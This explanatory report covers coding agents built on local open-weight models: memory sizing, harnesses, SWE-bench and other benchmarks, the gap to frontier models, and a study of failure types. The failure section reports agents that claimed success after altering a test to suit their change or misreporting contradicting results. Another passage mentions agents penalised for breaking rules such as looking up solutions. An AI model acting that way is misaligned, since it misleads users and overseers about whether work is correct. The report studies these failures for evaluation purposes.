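# Open-Weight Local Models as Coding Agents: The Gap to Frontier Models and What Test and Lint Feedback Does to It

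## What is a local coding agent?

A local coding agent is a program that changes software using a language model that runs on the user's own computer. Given a request such as a bug report, it opens the project's files, edits them, runs commands and uses the output to choose the next step. Better-known agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work the same way, but they normally send the text of the task to a stronger model in a company's data centre. Error messages from compilers, linters and tests might narrow the gap between local and stronger models, but the stronger models receive the same messages and could easily improve just as much.

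### Models, weights and memory

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, and produces its reply one token at a time. Its parameters, or weights, hold what it has learned. They are billions of numbers whose values are set by training.

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders can also modify and adapt it, as CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a European policy paper, points out. Raschka's mid-2026 tutorial, *Using Local Coding Agents*, ranks GLM 5.2 as the strongest open-weight model at the time but notes that it is too large for consumer hardware. A local model is an open-weight model small enough to run on one laptop, workstation or server with a single GPU, the graphics chip that does most of the arithmetic. A frontier model is one of the strongest models available at a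 given date, and people normally use it through a company's cloud service.

Whether a model fits on a machine depends mostly on how many parameters it has and how many bits each one takes:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually release models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Thirty billion parameters then take 60 GB, which is more than most single graphics cards hold. At 8 bits the same model takes 30 GB, and at 4 bits it takes 15 GB. Published figures run a little higher because a running model needs some working space. Google lists these approximate requirements for three sizes of its open-weight Gemma 4 family, with 20 percent added for overhead:

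| Bits per parameter | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 26B A4B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26.7 GB | 57.7 GB | 69.9 GB |
| 8 | 13.4 GB | 28.8 GB | 34.9 GB |
| 4 | 6.7 GB | 14.4 GB | 17.5 GB |

Quantization stores the parameters with fewer bits by rounding them. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the common formats store each parameter as a small whole number and keep a more precise scaling factor for each group of parameters. Rounding lowers the model's quality somewhat. To limit the loss, Google also offers versions made with quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding so that the model learns to compensate. Google reports that these versions perform nearly identically to the 16-bit originals.

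The "A4B" in the table marks a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the parameters for each token. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 26 billion parameters and uses 4 billion of them at a time. It is faster than an ordinary model of the same size because each token needs less arithmetic, but all 26 billion parameters still have to be loaded into memory, since the next token may need different ones. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is also a mixture of experts, and Raschka uses it as the main example of a good local model. The download is about 22 GB, or roughly five bits per parameter, and the model needs 30 to 40 GB of memory when running. It generated about 40 tokens a second on a recent Mac Mini.

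A model needs memory for the text it is processing as well as for its weights. Its context window is the most text it can take into account at once, including both what it reads and what it writes, and memory use grows as the window fills. The larger Gemma 4 models have a window of 256,000 tokens.

### Reasons to run a model locally

The most obvious reason to run a model locally is privacy, because code and documents can stay on the machine. Raschka would rather have a local model process personal receipts than send them to OpenAI or Anthropic. Someone who already owns the hardware pays only for electricity and doesn't face subscription limits or price increases. A local model also works without an internet connection, such as on a plane. And it stays the same until its owner replaces it, whereas a provider's upgrade can break a workflow that relied on the old version.

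Privacy also depends on the software around the model. Raschka recommends having a trusted agent audit the source code of any new agent program, and did this with Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source one. Even with a local model, Qwen Code can send session identifiers and other usage data to Alibaba's servers until the user turns that off. Codex and Claude Code have similar defaults. Raschka still does most daily work in those two with cloud models, and has found the subscription limits generous enough not to worry about cost.

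### The harness and the agent loop

On its own, a model cannot open a file. It answers one prompt at a time and keeps no memory between calls. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the two at the tool call, a structured request such as "run this command in this folder" that the model writes and the harness executes. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also counts memory, permission limits and sandboxes (closed-off environments for running code) as parts of the harness. Some writers use "scaffold" to mean the harness, while others use it only for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from.

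The model and the harness need not come from the same company. Codex can use any server that accepts its request format, and Raschka ran Qwen3.6 inside both Codex and Claude Code using Ollama, a program that serves downloaded models on the user's own machine. A test of an agent therefore always tests the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains.

The harness runs the model in a cycle called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model again. If it responds with a final message, the cycle ends and control returns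 to the user.

A small real bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, illustrates this. SymPy's function `kernS` turns text into a formula. A user reported that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` crashed because the code used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces the report. An agent might handle it like this.

The harness sends the report to the model, and the model returns a tool call that searches the project for `def kernS`. The harness runs the search and adds the file name and line number to the prompt. A second tool call opens that part of the file, where the fault is easy to find. The line `hit = kern in s` uses `kern`, but `kern` is only given a value inside an `if` block that this input skips. A third tool call edits the file so that `hit` is false in that case. A fourth runs a one-line script with the formula from the report.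 If the script had crashed, the harness would have added the error text to the prompt, and the model could have tried another edit. Instead, the script prints the formula. The model then writes a short message to the user with no tool call in it, and the loop stops.

The loop did not require the fourth step. The run ends when the model produces a final message, whether or not anyone has checked the code. The prompt also grows at every step, because each result stays in it. In one Claude Code run that Raschka logged, the model took in about 578,000 tokens over 25 turns and wrote about 4,500. Before each reply, a local machine has to process any part of the prompt it has not cached from the previous step, a stage called prefill.

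### What the checking tools report

Programmers have better ways to check code than running a script by hand. A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run and reports where the code breaks the rules of the language. Type checkers and linters examine code without running it. A type checker reports where code uses the wrong kind of value, such as text where a function expects a number, and a linter reports suspicious or badly formed code, such as an unused variable. A unit test runs one small piece of the program on a known input and reports whether the result matches the expected one.

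Several of these checks would have missed the `kernS` bug. The faulty function is valid Python with no type mismatches. Some linters and type checkers have a rule for variables that may be unassigned, which would probably have flagged `kern`, but not every project turns it on. A unit test exposes the crash only if its input skips the `if` block.

When a harness runs a check, returns the errors to the model and lets it revise the code, that makes one feedback round.

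### Grading an agent

An agent can use all of these tools while it works, but it is scored on separate tests that it never sees. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 with the researchers who built the original SWE-bench a year earlier.

Each task is a problem that volunteers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the project as it was before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. The graders then run two sets of hidden tests. The first set comes from the original human fix, and its tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. For the `kernS` task, the new line in that set checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` gives the right formula. The tests in the second set pass both before and after the human fix, and check whether the agent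 has broken something else. The agent solves a task only if every test in both sets passes, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks it solves.

The scheme depends on fair tests, and the original SWE-bench had many bad ones. In one task, a scikit-learn user reported that a function ignored one of its options. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had settled on later, in a discussion the agent could not read. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to look for such cases. Three of them reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped a task if any one of the three raised a serious objection. That removed 68.3 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the 500 from the rest.

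Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, describes the precautions the research institute takes when it runs the benchmark itself. The agent works in an isolated container with no network access. Epoch deletes the project's history after the bug report because it contains the human solution. It also leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, so its scores cover 484. Because a score reflects both the model and the harness, the SWE-bench site keeps a separate "Bash Only" ranking meant for comparing the models themselves.

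SWE-bench Verified has become a poor way to compare the strongest models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. Experts found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks. For instance, one hidden test imports a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. The flawed tasks make up 16 percent of the whole set, well above the 5 to 10 percent that Brand and Denain (2025) had estimated for Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite the original fix or the task text for some tasks, which means they had seen them in training. The company has stopped reporting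 SWE-bench Verified scores and recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch now labels the older one "Flawed". A gap of a few points between two leading models on it therefore means very little, but a wide gap between a small model and a large one probably still mostly reflects ability.

SWE-bench Verified is also a fair guide to what a moderately sized task is, namely a change to an existing project that would take a developer from some minutes to a few hours. The developers who screened the benchmark estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer, and Brand and Denain compared those estimates with the human fixes. About 39 percent of the tasks were rated at under 15 minutes, and their fixes changed five lines on average. Another 52 percent were rated at 15 minutes to an hour and averaged 14 lines. The 8 percent rated at one to four hours averaged 50 lines, and three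 tasks were rated longer than that. Most of the tasks (87 percent) were bug fixes, and nearly half came from one project, the web framework Django.

The time estimates are probably too low. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers fix six of the tasks, the four labelled "under 15 minutes" took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the whole scale, and Brand and Denain could not tell how well the engineers knew the projects. Even if the tasks take somewhat longer than estimated, the benchmark tests short jobs much more than an afternoon's work, since only 45 of its 500 tasks are estimated to take more than an hour.

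## How far behind the leading cloud models are the models that fit on one machine?

Reports that open models have almost caught up with the frontier are usually about models too large for any laptop. According to Willison's blog post *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026), GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, their weights alone take about 377 GB and 850 GB. A model of about 30 billion parameters is further behind the frontier than these larger models. Developers who want an agent on their own machine face that wider gap, but most published comparisons measure how far behind the larger models are.

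### Frontier models and the best open-weight models

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, averages their results on nine evaluations into one number, the Intelligence Index. Version 5, published on 27 October 2026, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and a general group that covers difficult questions and factual recall. The questions or answers are private for 60 percent of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

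Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. The highest score that Artificial Analysis counted as open-weight was 46, for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The gap was 12 points, compared with 3 on version 4.3. Among the models that people could already download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led with 32. They were 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and 4 points behind Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller cloud models.

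Artificial Analysis removed three evaluations, added two and revised three others between versions 4.3 and 5, so a point is not the same size on both versions. The gap's growth from 3 points to 12 therefore does not mean that open-weight models got worse.

Three science and knowledge tests account for more than 8 of the 12 points, based on the published scores and assuming that the index is a plain weighted average. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, counts for 10 percent of the index. Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37 percent, which adds about 3.1 index points to the gap. Terminal-Bench-Science, in which agents carry out research tasks through a command line, adds about 3.8 points, and a set of physics problems called CritPt adds 1.6. Opus 5.5 also led every open-weight model by at least 18 percentage points on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, which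 adds at least 2.7 index points. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model, 67 percent, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a terminal. The gap between these two models as coding agents is therefore probably smaller than the overall index suggests.

Epoch AI combines a model's results on different benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, it estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, by four months on average. The average gap in ECI was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

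An open-weight model's lag is the time between the date closed models reached its score and its own release. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and has an ECI of about 152. Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, has 153, so closed models reached that level at least five months earlier. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 159, about 8 points higher. These placements are rough, because Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150) and GPT-5.5 (158).

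Epoch AI's estimates of the lag, collected on its page *Open-weight models*, vary with the date and the skill tested. Epoch put the general lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. It found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months in cybersecurity that October.

A separate 2026 analysis found longer lags by splitting 17 benchmarks into eight private and nine public ones. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percent, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 of these crossings, the analysis estimated a current lag of 8 to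 10 months on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. In both groups the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

This method shows that the best open-weight models perform about as well on private tests as closed models did 8 to 10 months earlier. It only counts gaps that an open-weight model has already closed, so it cannot show how long the best open-weight models will need to reach today's frontier.

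### Frontier models and models that fit on one machine

On 4 December 2026 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, the successor to the Qwen3.6 model of the same size that Raschka ran on a Mac Mini. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, and a context window of more than a million tokens. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify the model and use it commercially.

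The full download has 57 billion parameters, according to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team. The main model accounts for 35 billion of them, according to *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 智东西. Another 20 billion are n-gram embeddings, which are stored values for short runs of tokens, and 2 billion belong to a component that predicts several tokens at once. The n-gram embeddings take up no extra memory on the graphics chip. Unsloth, a team that makes quantized versions of models, says its 3-bit version runs with 18 GB of memory and 20 GB of disk space, so it fits on some ordinary laptops.

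Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 25 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at its highest reasoning setting, more than any other model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. Its predecessor, Qwen3.8 27B, scores 20, as does Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines Lab released two weeks earlier.

The leading cloud models had also improved since October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists it at 65 on version 5.0.1 of the index, a small revision that still has nine evaluations. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points over GPT-6 Astra's 57, which puts it at 62. The strongest local model therefore trails the two strongest cloud models by 40 and 37 points.

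Most of that distance is between the frontier models and all downloadable models, whatever their size. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, the best downloadable models in October, are only 7 points above Qwen4-35B-A3B, and Ling-3.2-air, which has 124 billion parameters, is 2 points below Qwen. On this index, using a much bigger computer brings only a modest improvement, at least until Moonshot releases the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

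The leading scores also depend on how long the cloud models work on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its maximum effort setting, at about $10 per task, and 35 at its lowest, at about $1. Even at the lowest setting, it beat the best local model by about 10 points. Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 44 minutes and $26.54 per task to score 65. Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $0.55 per task for Qwen4-35B-A3B at hosted prices, about 1/48 as much.

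Local models looked much better on earlier versions of the index. In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, the highest among the models with fewer than 32 billion parameters that Artificial Analysis (2026) compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 led the whole field with 57. In July, Claude Opus 5 led with 61 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In August, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52, the highest among 135 open-weight models of similar size (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). Willison called Qwen3.8 27B astonishing because it scored one point below GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are dozens of times its size.

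| Period in 2026 | Index version | Leading frontier model | Leading local-size model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4: 57 | Qwen3.5 27B: 42 | 15 |
| July and August | 4 (minor revisions) | Claude Opus 5: 61 | Qwen3.8 27B: 52 | 9 |
| November and December | 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Qwen4-35B-A3B: 25 | 40 |

Each row compares scores from roughly the same version, but the rows do not form a trend. Qwen3.8 27B went from 52 points to 20 without any change to the model, so comparing its August score with a cloud model's October score would be meaningless.

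Epoch's data allow a rough estimate of how many months local models lag. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model with 35 billion parameters (3 billion active) that Alibaba released in February 2026, has an ECI of about 145. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has an ECI of 147, so Qwen 3.5 Flash was at least ten months behind. This agrees with Epoch's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier of a year earlier or less. For broad benchmarks, "about a year" is a reasonable summary.

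### Scores on coding tasks alone

Only a quarter of the Intelligence Index is coding, so the 40 points are a poor guide to how a local model would do as a coding agent. FrontierCode 2.0 tests that more directly. The company Cognition built it from 132 tasks in open-source repositories and keeps the tasks private. Graders judge whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's change, and an attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero.

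| Model | Kind | FrontierCode 2.0 | Who published the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Frontier | 46% | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra | Frontier | 42% | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 28% | Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Over 100 billion parameters | 27.1% | Alibaba |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Local | 16.1% | Alibaba |

The local model scores about a third as high as the leader. The comparison is inexact because Artificial Analysis ran its models in its own harness, Stirrup, and Alibaba may have used different settings, but a gap of 30 percentage points is probably too large for the settings to explain.

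Alibaba's other results are less discouraging. On DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering benchmark, Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 61.8, beating the larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which scored 58.7 and had led it by 11 points on FrontierCode. Qwen4-35B-A3B also beat the larger model on NL2Repo, a test of building code repositories. On Terminal-Bench 4.1 it beat Qwen3.8 27B but trailed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. 凤凰网's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reports that it beat the previous generation's model on 10 of 12 tests. Developers choose which tests to publish, so these results are better evidence of progress from one Qwen model to the next than of the distance to the frontier.

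The Coding Agent Index, a separate ranking, scores a model together with its harness. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, it gives equal weight to Terminal-Bench 4.1, FrontierCode 2.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA, a set of 124 technical questions. Each agent attempts every task three times. An attempt that would otherwise pass scores zero if the agent broke the rules, for example by looking up the solution.

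The Coding Agent Index suggests that OpenAI's progress in November was mostly outside coding. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index but the same on the Coding Agent Index. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model in the same release, lost 3 points on the Coding Agent Index, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers to the technical questions. If the coding gap between local models and OpenAI's best widened that month, it widened by much less than the general scores imply.

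Benchmarks built from open-source projects may also overstate every model's ability, since companies' own code follows rules that no model has seen. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test on code licensed from businesses. One task is to repair an invoicing service that has stopped charging tax. Each business on the platform handles tax differently and some customers are exempt, so the agent has to work out from the code and connected services which rule applies to whom. Specific Labs tested eight pairs of model and harness on ten such tasks. Each pair attempted each task eight times, for a total of 640 runs.

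| Model | Harness | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 16.2% |

Even the best agent failed more than 60 percent of the time. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, finished 10 points behind the leader and ahead of several cloud models, but each figure rests on only 80 runs. Chance alone could move each figure by about ten points either way, and probably by more, because the 80 runs cover only ten tasks. No local model was tested. One would probably do worse than GLM 5.3, because these tasks depend heavily on exploring an unfamiliar system, but the table doesn't show how much worse.

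### Why the measures disagree

The 9-point gap in August and the 40-point gap in December are both correct, but they don't measure the same distance. They differ partly because of saturation. When the strongest models answer nearly every question in a test correctly, their scores can barely rise, while weaker models keep gaining and appear to catch up. Artificial Analysis has rebuilt its index repeatedly for this reason. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that version 4.0 dropped three tests, covering general knowledge, competition mathematics and competition coding. GPT-5.2 led the new version with 51, and the best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, scored 42.

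Very hard tests distort comparisons in the opposite way, by bunching weak models together at the bottom. Most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis ran on Terminal-Bench-Science scored under 10 percent. A local model could improve a good deal before its score on such a test moved. FrontierCode probably has a similar effect, because it gives zero to any change that fails one blocking check, even a change that is nearly good enough.

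Estimates also disagree because some indexes average scores for different skills. The April version of the Intelligence Index gave 31 points to Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B and 37 to Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a model of similar design. On SWE-bench Verified, Alibaba Cloud reports 17.4 percent for the Gemma model and 70.0 percent for the Qwen one. Alibaba had an interest in that result and may have used a harness that suited its own model better. Still, of two models only 6 points apart on a general index, one can evidently be a usable coding agent while the other hardly works.

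The most contested explanation is that developers train their models on public benchmarks, deliberately or not. OpenAI found signs of this on SWE-bench Verified, even in frontier models. Developers can also train on the type of task that benchmarks contain. If makers of open-weight models do this more than makers of closed ones, public benchmarks understate the gap. The same Alibaba table gives Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 73.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, while its successor scores 16.1 percent on FrontierCode, which is private. The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so the drop does not prove that anyone trained on the answers.

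Better evidence comes from the 17 benchmarks, where the lag on private tests was nearly double the lag on public ones. The two groups contain entirely different tests and still show the same rise since early 2025, so the lag is unlikely to be an accident of one or two benchmarks. Several things could make the private figure too large, however:

- To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower a model's score.
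- OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and companies' systems had processed questions from another, ARC-AGI. Both would help closed models.
- The private group has a different mix of skills. All three benchmarks in the analysis's reasoning category are private, and reasoning showed the longest lag.

The September and October results don't settle whether public tests understate the gap, either. Artificial Analysis describes FrontierCode and CritPt as private, yet the gap to the best open-weight model was wider on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science than on either of them. On the private company code of Real-SWE, GLM 5.3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been within 2 points of the top of the Intelligence Index in July. Public tests probably do understate the gap, since both the lag analysis and the usual incentives point that way, but it is less certain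 that they understate it by a factor of two. There is even less evidence for local models, because the analysis tracked only the best open-weight models, and their makers' habits with training data may or may not carry over to small models.

The lag in months and the gap in points can also change by very different amounts when the frontier moves quickly. The top score on version 5 of the index rose from 58 to 65 within about three weeks of its launch. Any open-weight model that stayed the same fell 7 points further behind, but its lag grew by three weeks at most. A single strong open-weight release can shorten the lag by months in a day and still leave a large gap in points. If frontier models improve faster each year, a local model that stays twelve months behind will fall further behind in what it can do.

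## How do local agents fail, and how much depends on the software around the model?

A resolve rate counts the tasks an agent failed but does not record why. One agent may edit the wrong file, while another repeats the same search until its budget runs out. The score also depends on both the model and the harness, so a local model that looks weak may only be in an unsuitable harness. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) studied both problems by running every combination of three open-weight models and six harnesses on the same tasks, then sorting the failures by cause.

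### Three models in six harnesses

All three models fit on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. Qwen3-Coder-Next, from Alibaba, is a mixture of experts with 80 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them per token. At 8 bits its weights take about 80 GB, more than most personal computers can hold. GLM-4.7-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, has 30 billion parameters and also uses about 3 billion per token. Devstral-Small has 24 billion and uses all of them for every token. The French company Mistral developed it with All Hands AI, whose staff maintain OpenHands, one of the six harnesses.

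In four of the harnesses, the model chooses every step. OpenCode and OpenHands provide tools for running commands and editing files, SWE-agent has its own interface for inspecting a project and submitting a change, and mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line. The other two give the model fewer choices. In AutoCodeRover, the model searches the project's classes and methods and then writes a change. Agentless makes about four model calls in a fixed sequence to locate the fault and produce one change, and the model chooses no commands. Zhao and colleagues switched off the phases in which AutoCodeRover and Agentless normally test their changes.

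Each of the 18 pairings attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified once, for a total of 1,800 runs. The tasks cover all 12 projects in the benchmark, and their mix of difficulty is close to that of the full set. The table shows how many tasks each pairing solved.

| Model | OpenHands | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | Agentless | AutoCodeRover | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
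| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 63 | 61 | 57 | 22 | 39 | 19 | 44 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 42 | 51 | 49 | 51 | 23 | 28 | 28 |
| Devstral-Small | 54 | 44 | 22 | 31 | 17 | 27 | 37 |

Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 tasks with OpenHands, 22 with SWE-agent and 19 with AutoCodeRover. No harness was best for every model, and SWE-agent tied for first place when running GLM-4.7-Flash. Devstral-Small did best in OpenHands, whose maintainers helped build the model. It solved fewer than half as many tasks in mini-SWE-agent, so a test in that harness alone would probably have underrated it.

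With Qwen3-Coder-Next, Agentless solved 39 tasks without showing the model any command results. SWE-agent, which let the model run any command, solved 22 and made a median of 169 model calls per run. The freedom to keep working was evidently a drawback for this model in SWE-agent.

Different harnesses also solved different tasks. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the six harnesses solved 79 of the 100 tasks between them, 16 more than OpenHands alone, but only 5 tasks were solved by all six. Six attempts with one harness would also solve more tasks than one attempt. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the six harnesses with six attempts by one, so the results don't show that each harness has its own strengths or that a developer should keep several.

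### Five kinds of failure

Of the 1,800 runs, 1,100 failed, and each failed run received one of five labels.

In the largest group, 386 runs (35.1 percent), the agent looped without making progress or ran out of budget. It searches, reads and runs commands but never finishes a change. Each run could produce at most about 262,000 output tokens, and the harnesses had their own limits on steps and time. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) describes a Django task on which the model repeated a tool call from seven turns earlier without having edited any source file. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tests three larger open-weight models on a harder benchmark, reports that the median failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median solved run.

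Wrong or incomplete fixes account for 362 failures (32.9 percent). In these cases, the agent finished and edited at least one file that the human fix also changed, but its change failed the hidden tests. On the `kernS` bug, an agent would fail this way if it stopped the crash by making the function return nothing.

In 141 runs (12.8 percent), the agent claimed success without checking its work properly. This category includes runs where the agent ran no test, tested something other than the behaviour in the bug report, altered a test to suit its change, or ignored or misreported a result that contradicted its claim.

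Agents edited the wrong files in 129 runs (11.7 percent), meaning they changed none of the files that the human fix changed. This can easily happen when a bug report describes a symptom in one part of a project and the cause is in another.

In the remaining 82 failures (7.5 percent), the exchange between model and harness broke down. The harness could not execute a tool call, for instance because of its format, or a reply broke off partway, or the environment crashed, or the finished change got lost. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found an example of replies breaking off when they ran the local model Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode and in Anthropic's Claude Code. Both harnesses cap the length of a single reply. Claude Code's cap cut off replies in 52 runs, and each time Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its runs ended when the cap cut off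 a reply. Of those 34 runs, 33 failed.

The labels are approximate, because AI models assigned them. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 separately reviewed every failed run and agreed on 784 of the 1,100. Sonnet 5 then settled the rest. The reviewers used the first label that fitted, in this order: breakdown, loop, wrong files, insufficient validation, wrong fix. An agent that looped while editing the wrong file therefore counts only as a loop, and "wrong fix" covers whatever was left. The difference between 35.1 and 32.9 percent is too small to rank the two largest groups, but loops would remain much more common than breakdowns under any plausible relabelling.

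The mix differs by model:

| Share of the model's failures | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop or exhausted budget | 57% | 30% | 21% |
| Wrong or incomplete fix | 27% | 36% | 35% |
| Insufficient validation | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| Wrong files | 6% | 9% | 19% |
| Breakdown of the exchange | 5% | 13% | 5% |
| Number of failures | 339 | 356 | 405 |

Qwen3-Coder-Next solved the most tasks overall, and its failures were usually runs it did not finish. Devstral-Small was more likely to finish with a change that was in the wrong place or that it had not checked.

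The harness can change this pattern substantially. Loops and exhausted budgets made up 95 percent of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures in SWE-agent but 32 percent in OpenHands. They made up only 25 percent of Devstral-Small's failures in SWE-agent. Half of Devstral-Small's failed runs in mini-SWE-agent were loops, so many never reached the point where checking matters. Insufficient validation therefore made up a smaller share of its failures there (12 percent) than in OpenHands (24 percent), which isn't evidence of better checking.

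Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, reached a somewhat different conclusion. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks and found that each harness produced the same characteristic failures with both models. With only two models, they had less chance of seeing a harness's failures change from one model to another.

Error messages from checking tools are most useful to an agent that has written a change that does not work. The wrong fixes and the poorly checked ones fit this description, and together they make up 46 percent of the failures. An agent that keeps repeating a failing command already has an error message and is not using it, so one more feedback round would probably add little unless something also broke the loop.

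### Tokens per solved task

Long runs use a lot of tokens because the prompt grows at every step. Zhao and colleagues added up all input and output tokens, including those from failed runs, and divided the total by the number of solved tasks. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

| Harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 26.3 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
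| OpenHands | 15.6 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 9.5 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| SWE-agent | 87.8 | 11.0 | 6.7 |
| AutoCodeRover | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Agentless | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Qwen3-Coder-Next used 87.8 million tokens per solved task in SWE-agent, mostly because it looped for so long on tasks it never solved. Devstral-Small made the fewest calls in each of the five harnesses that work in repeated steps, with a median of 20 to 62 per run. But in mini-SWE-agent it used more tokens per solved task than GLM-4.7-Flash despite making fewer calls, partly because it solved less than half as many tasks.

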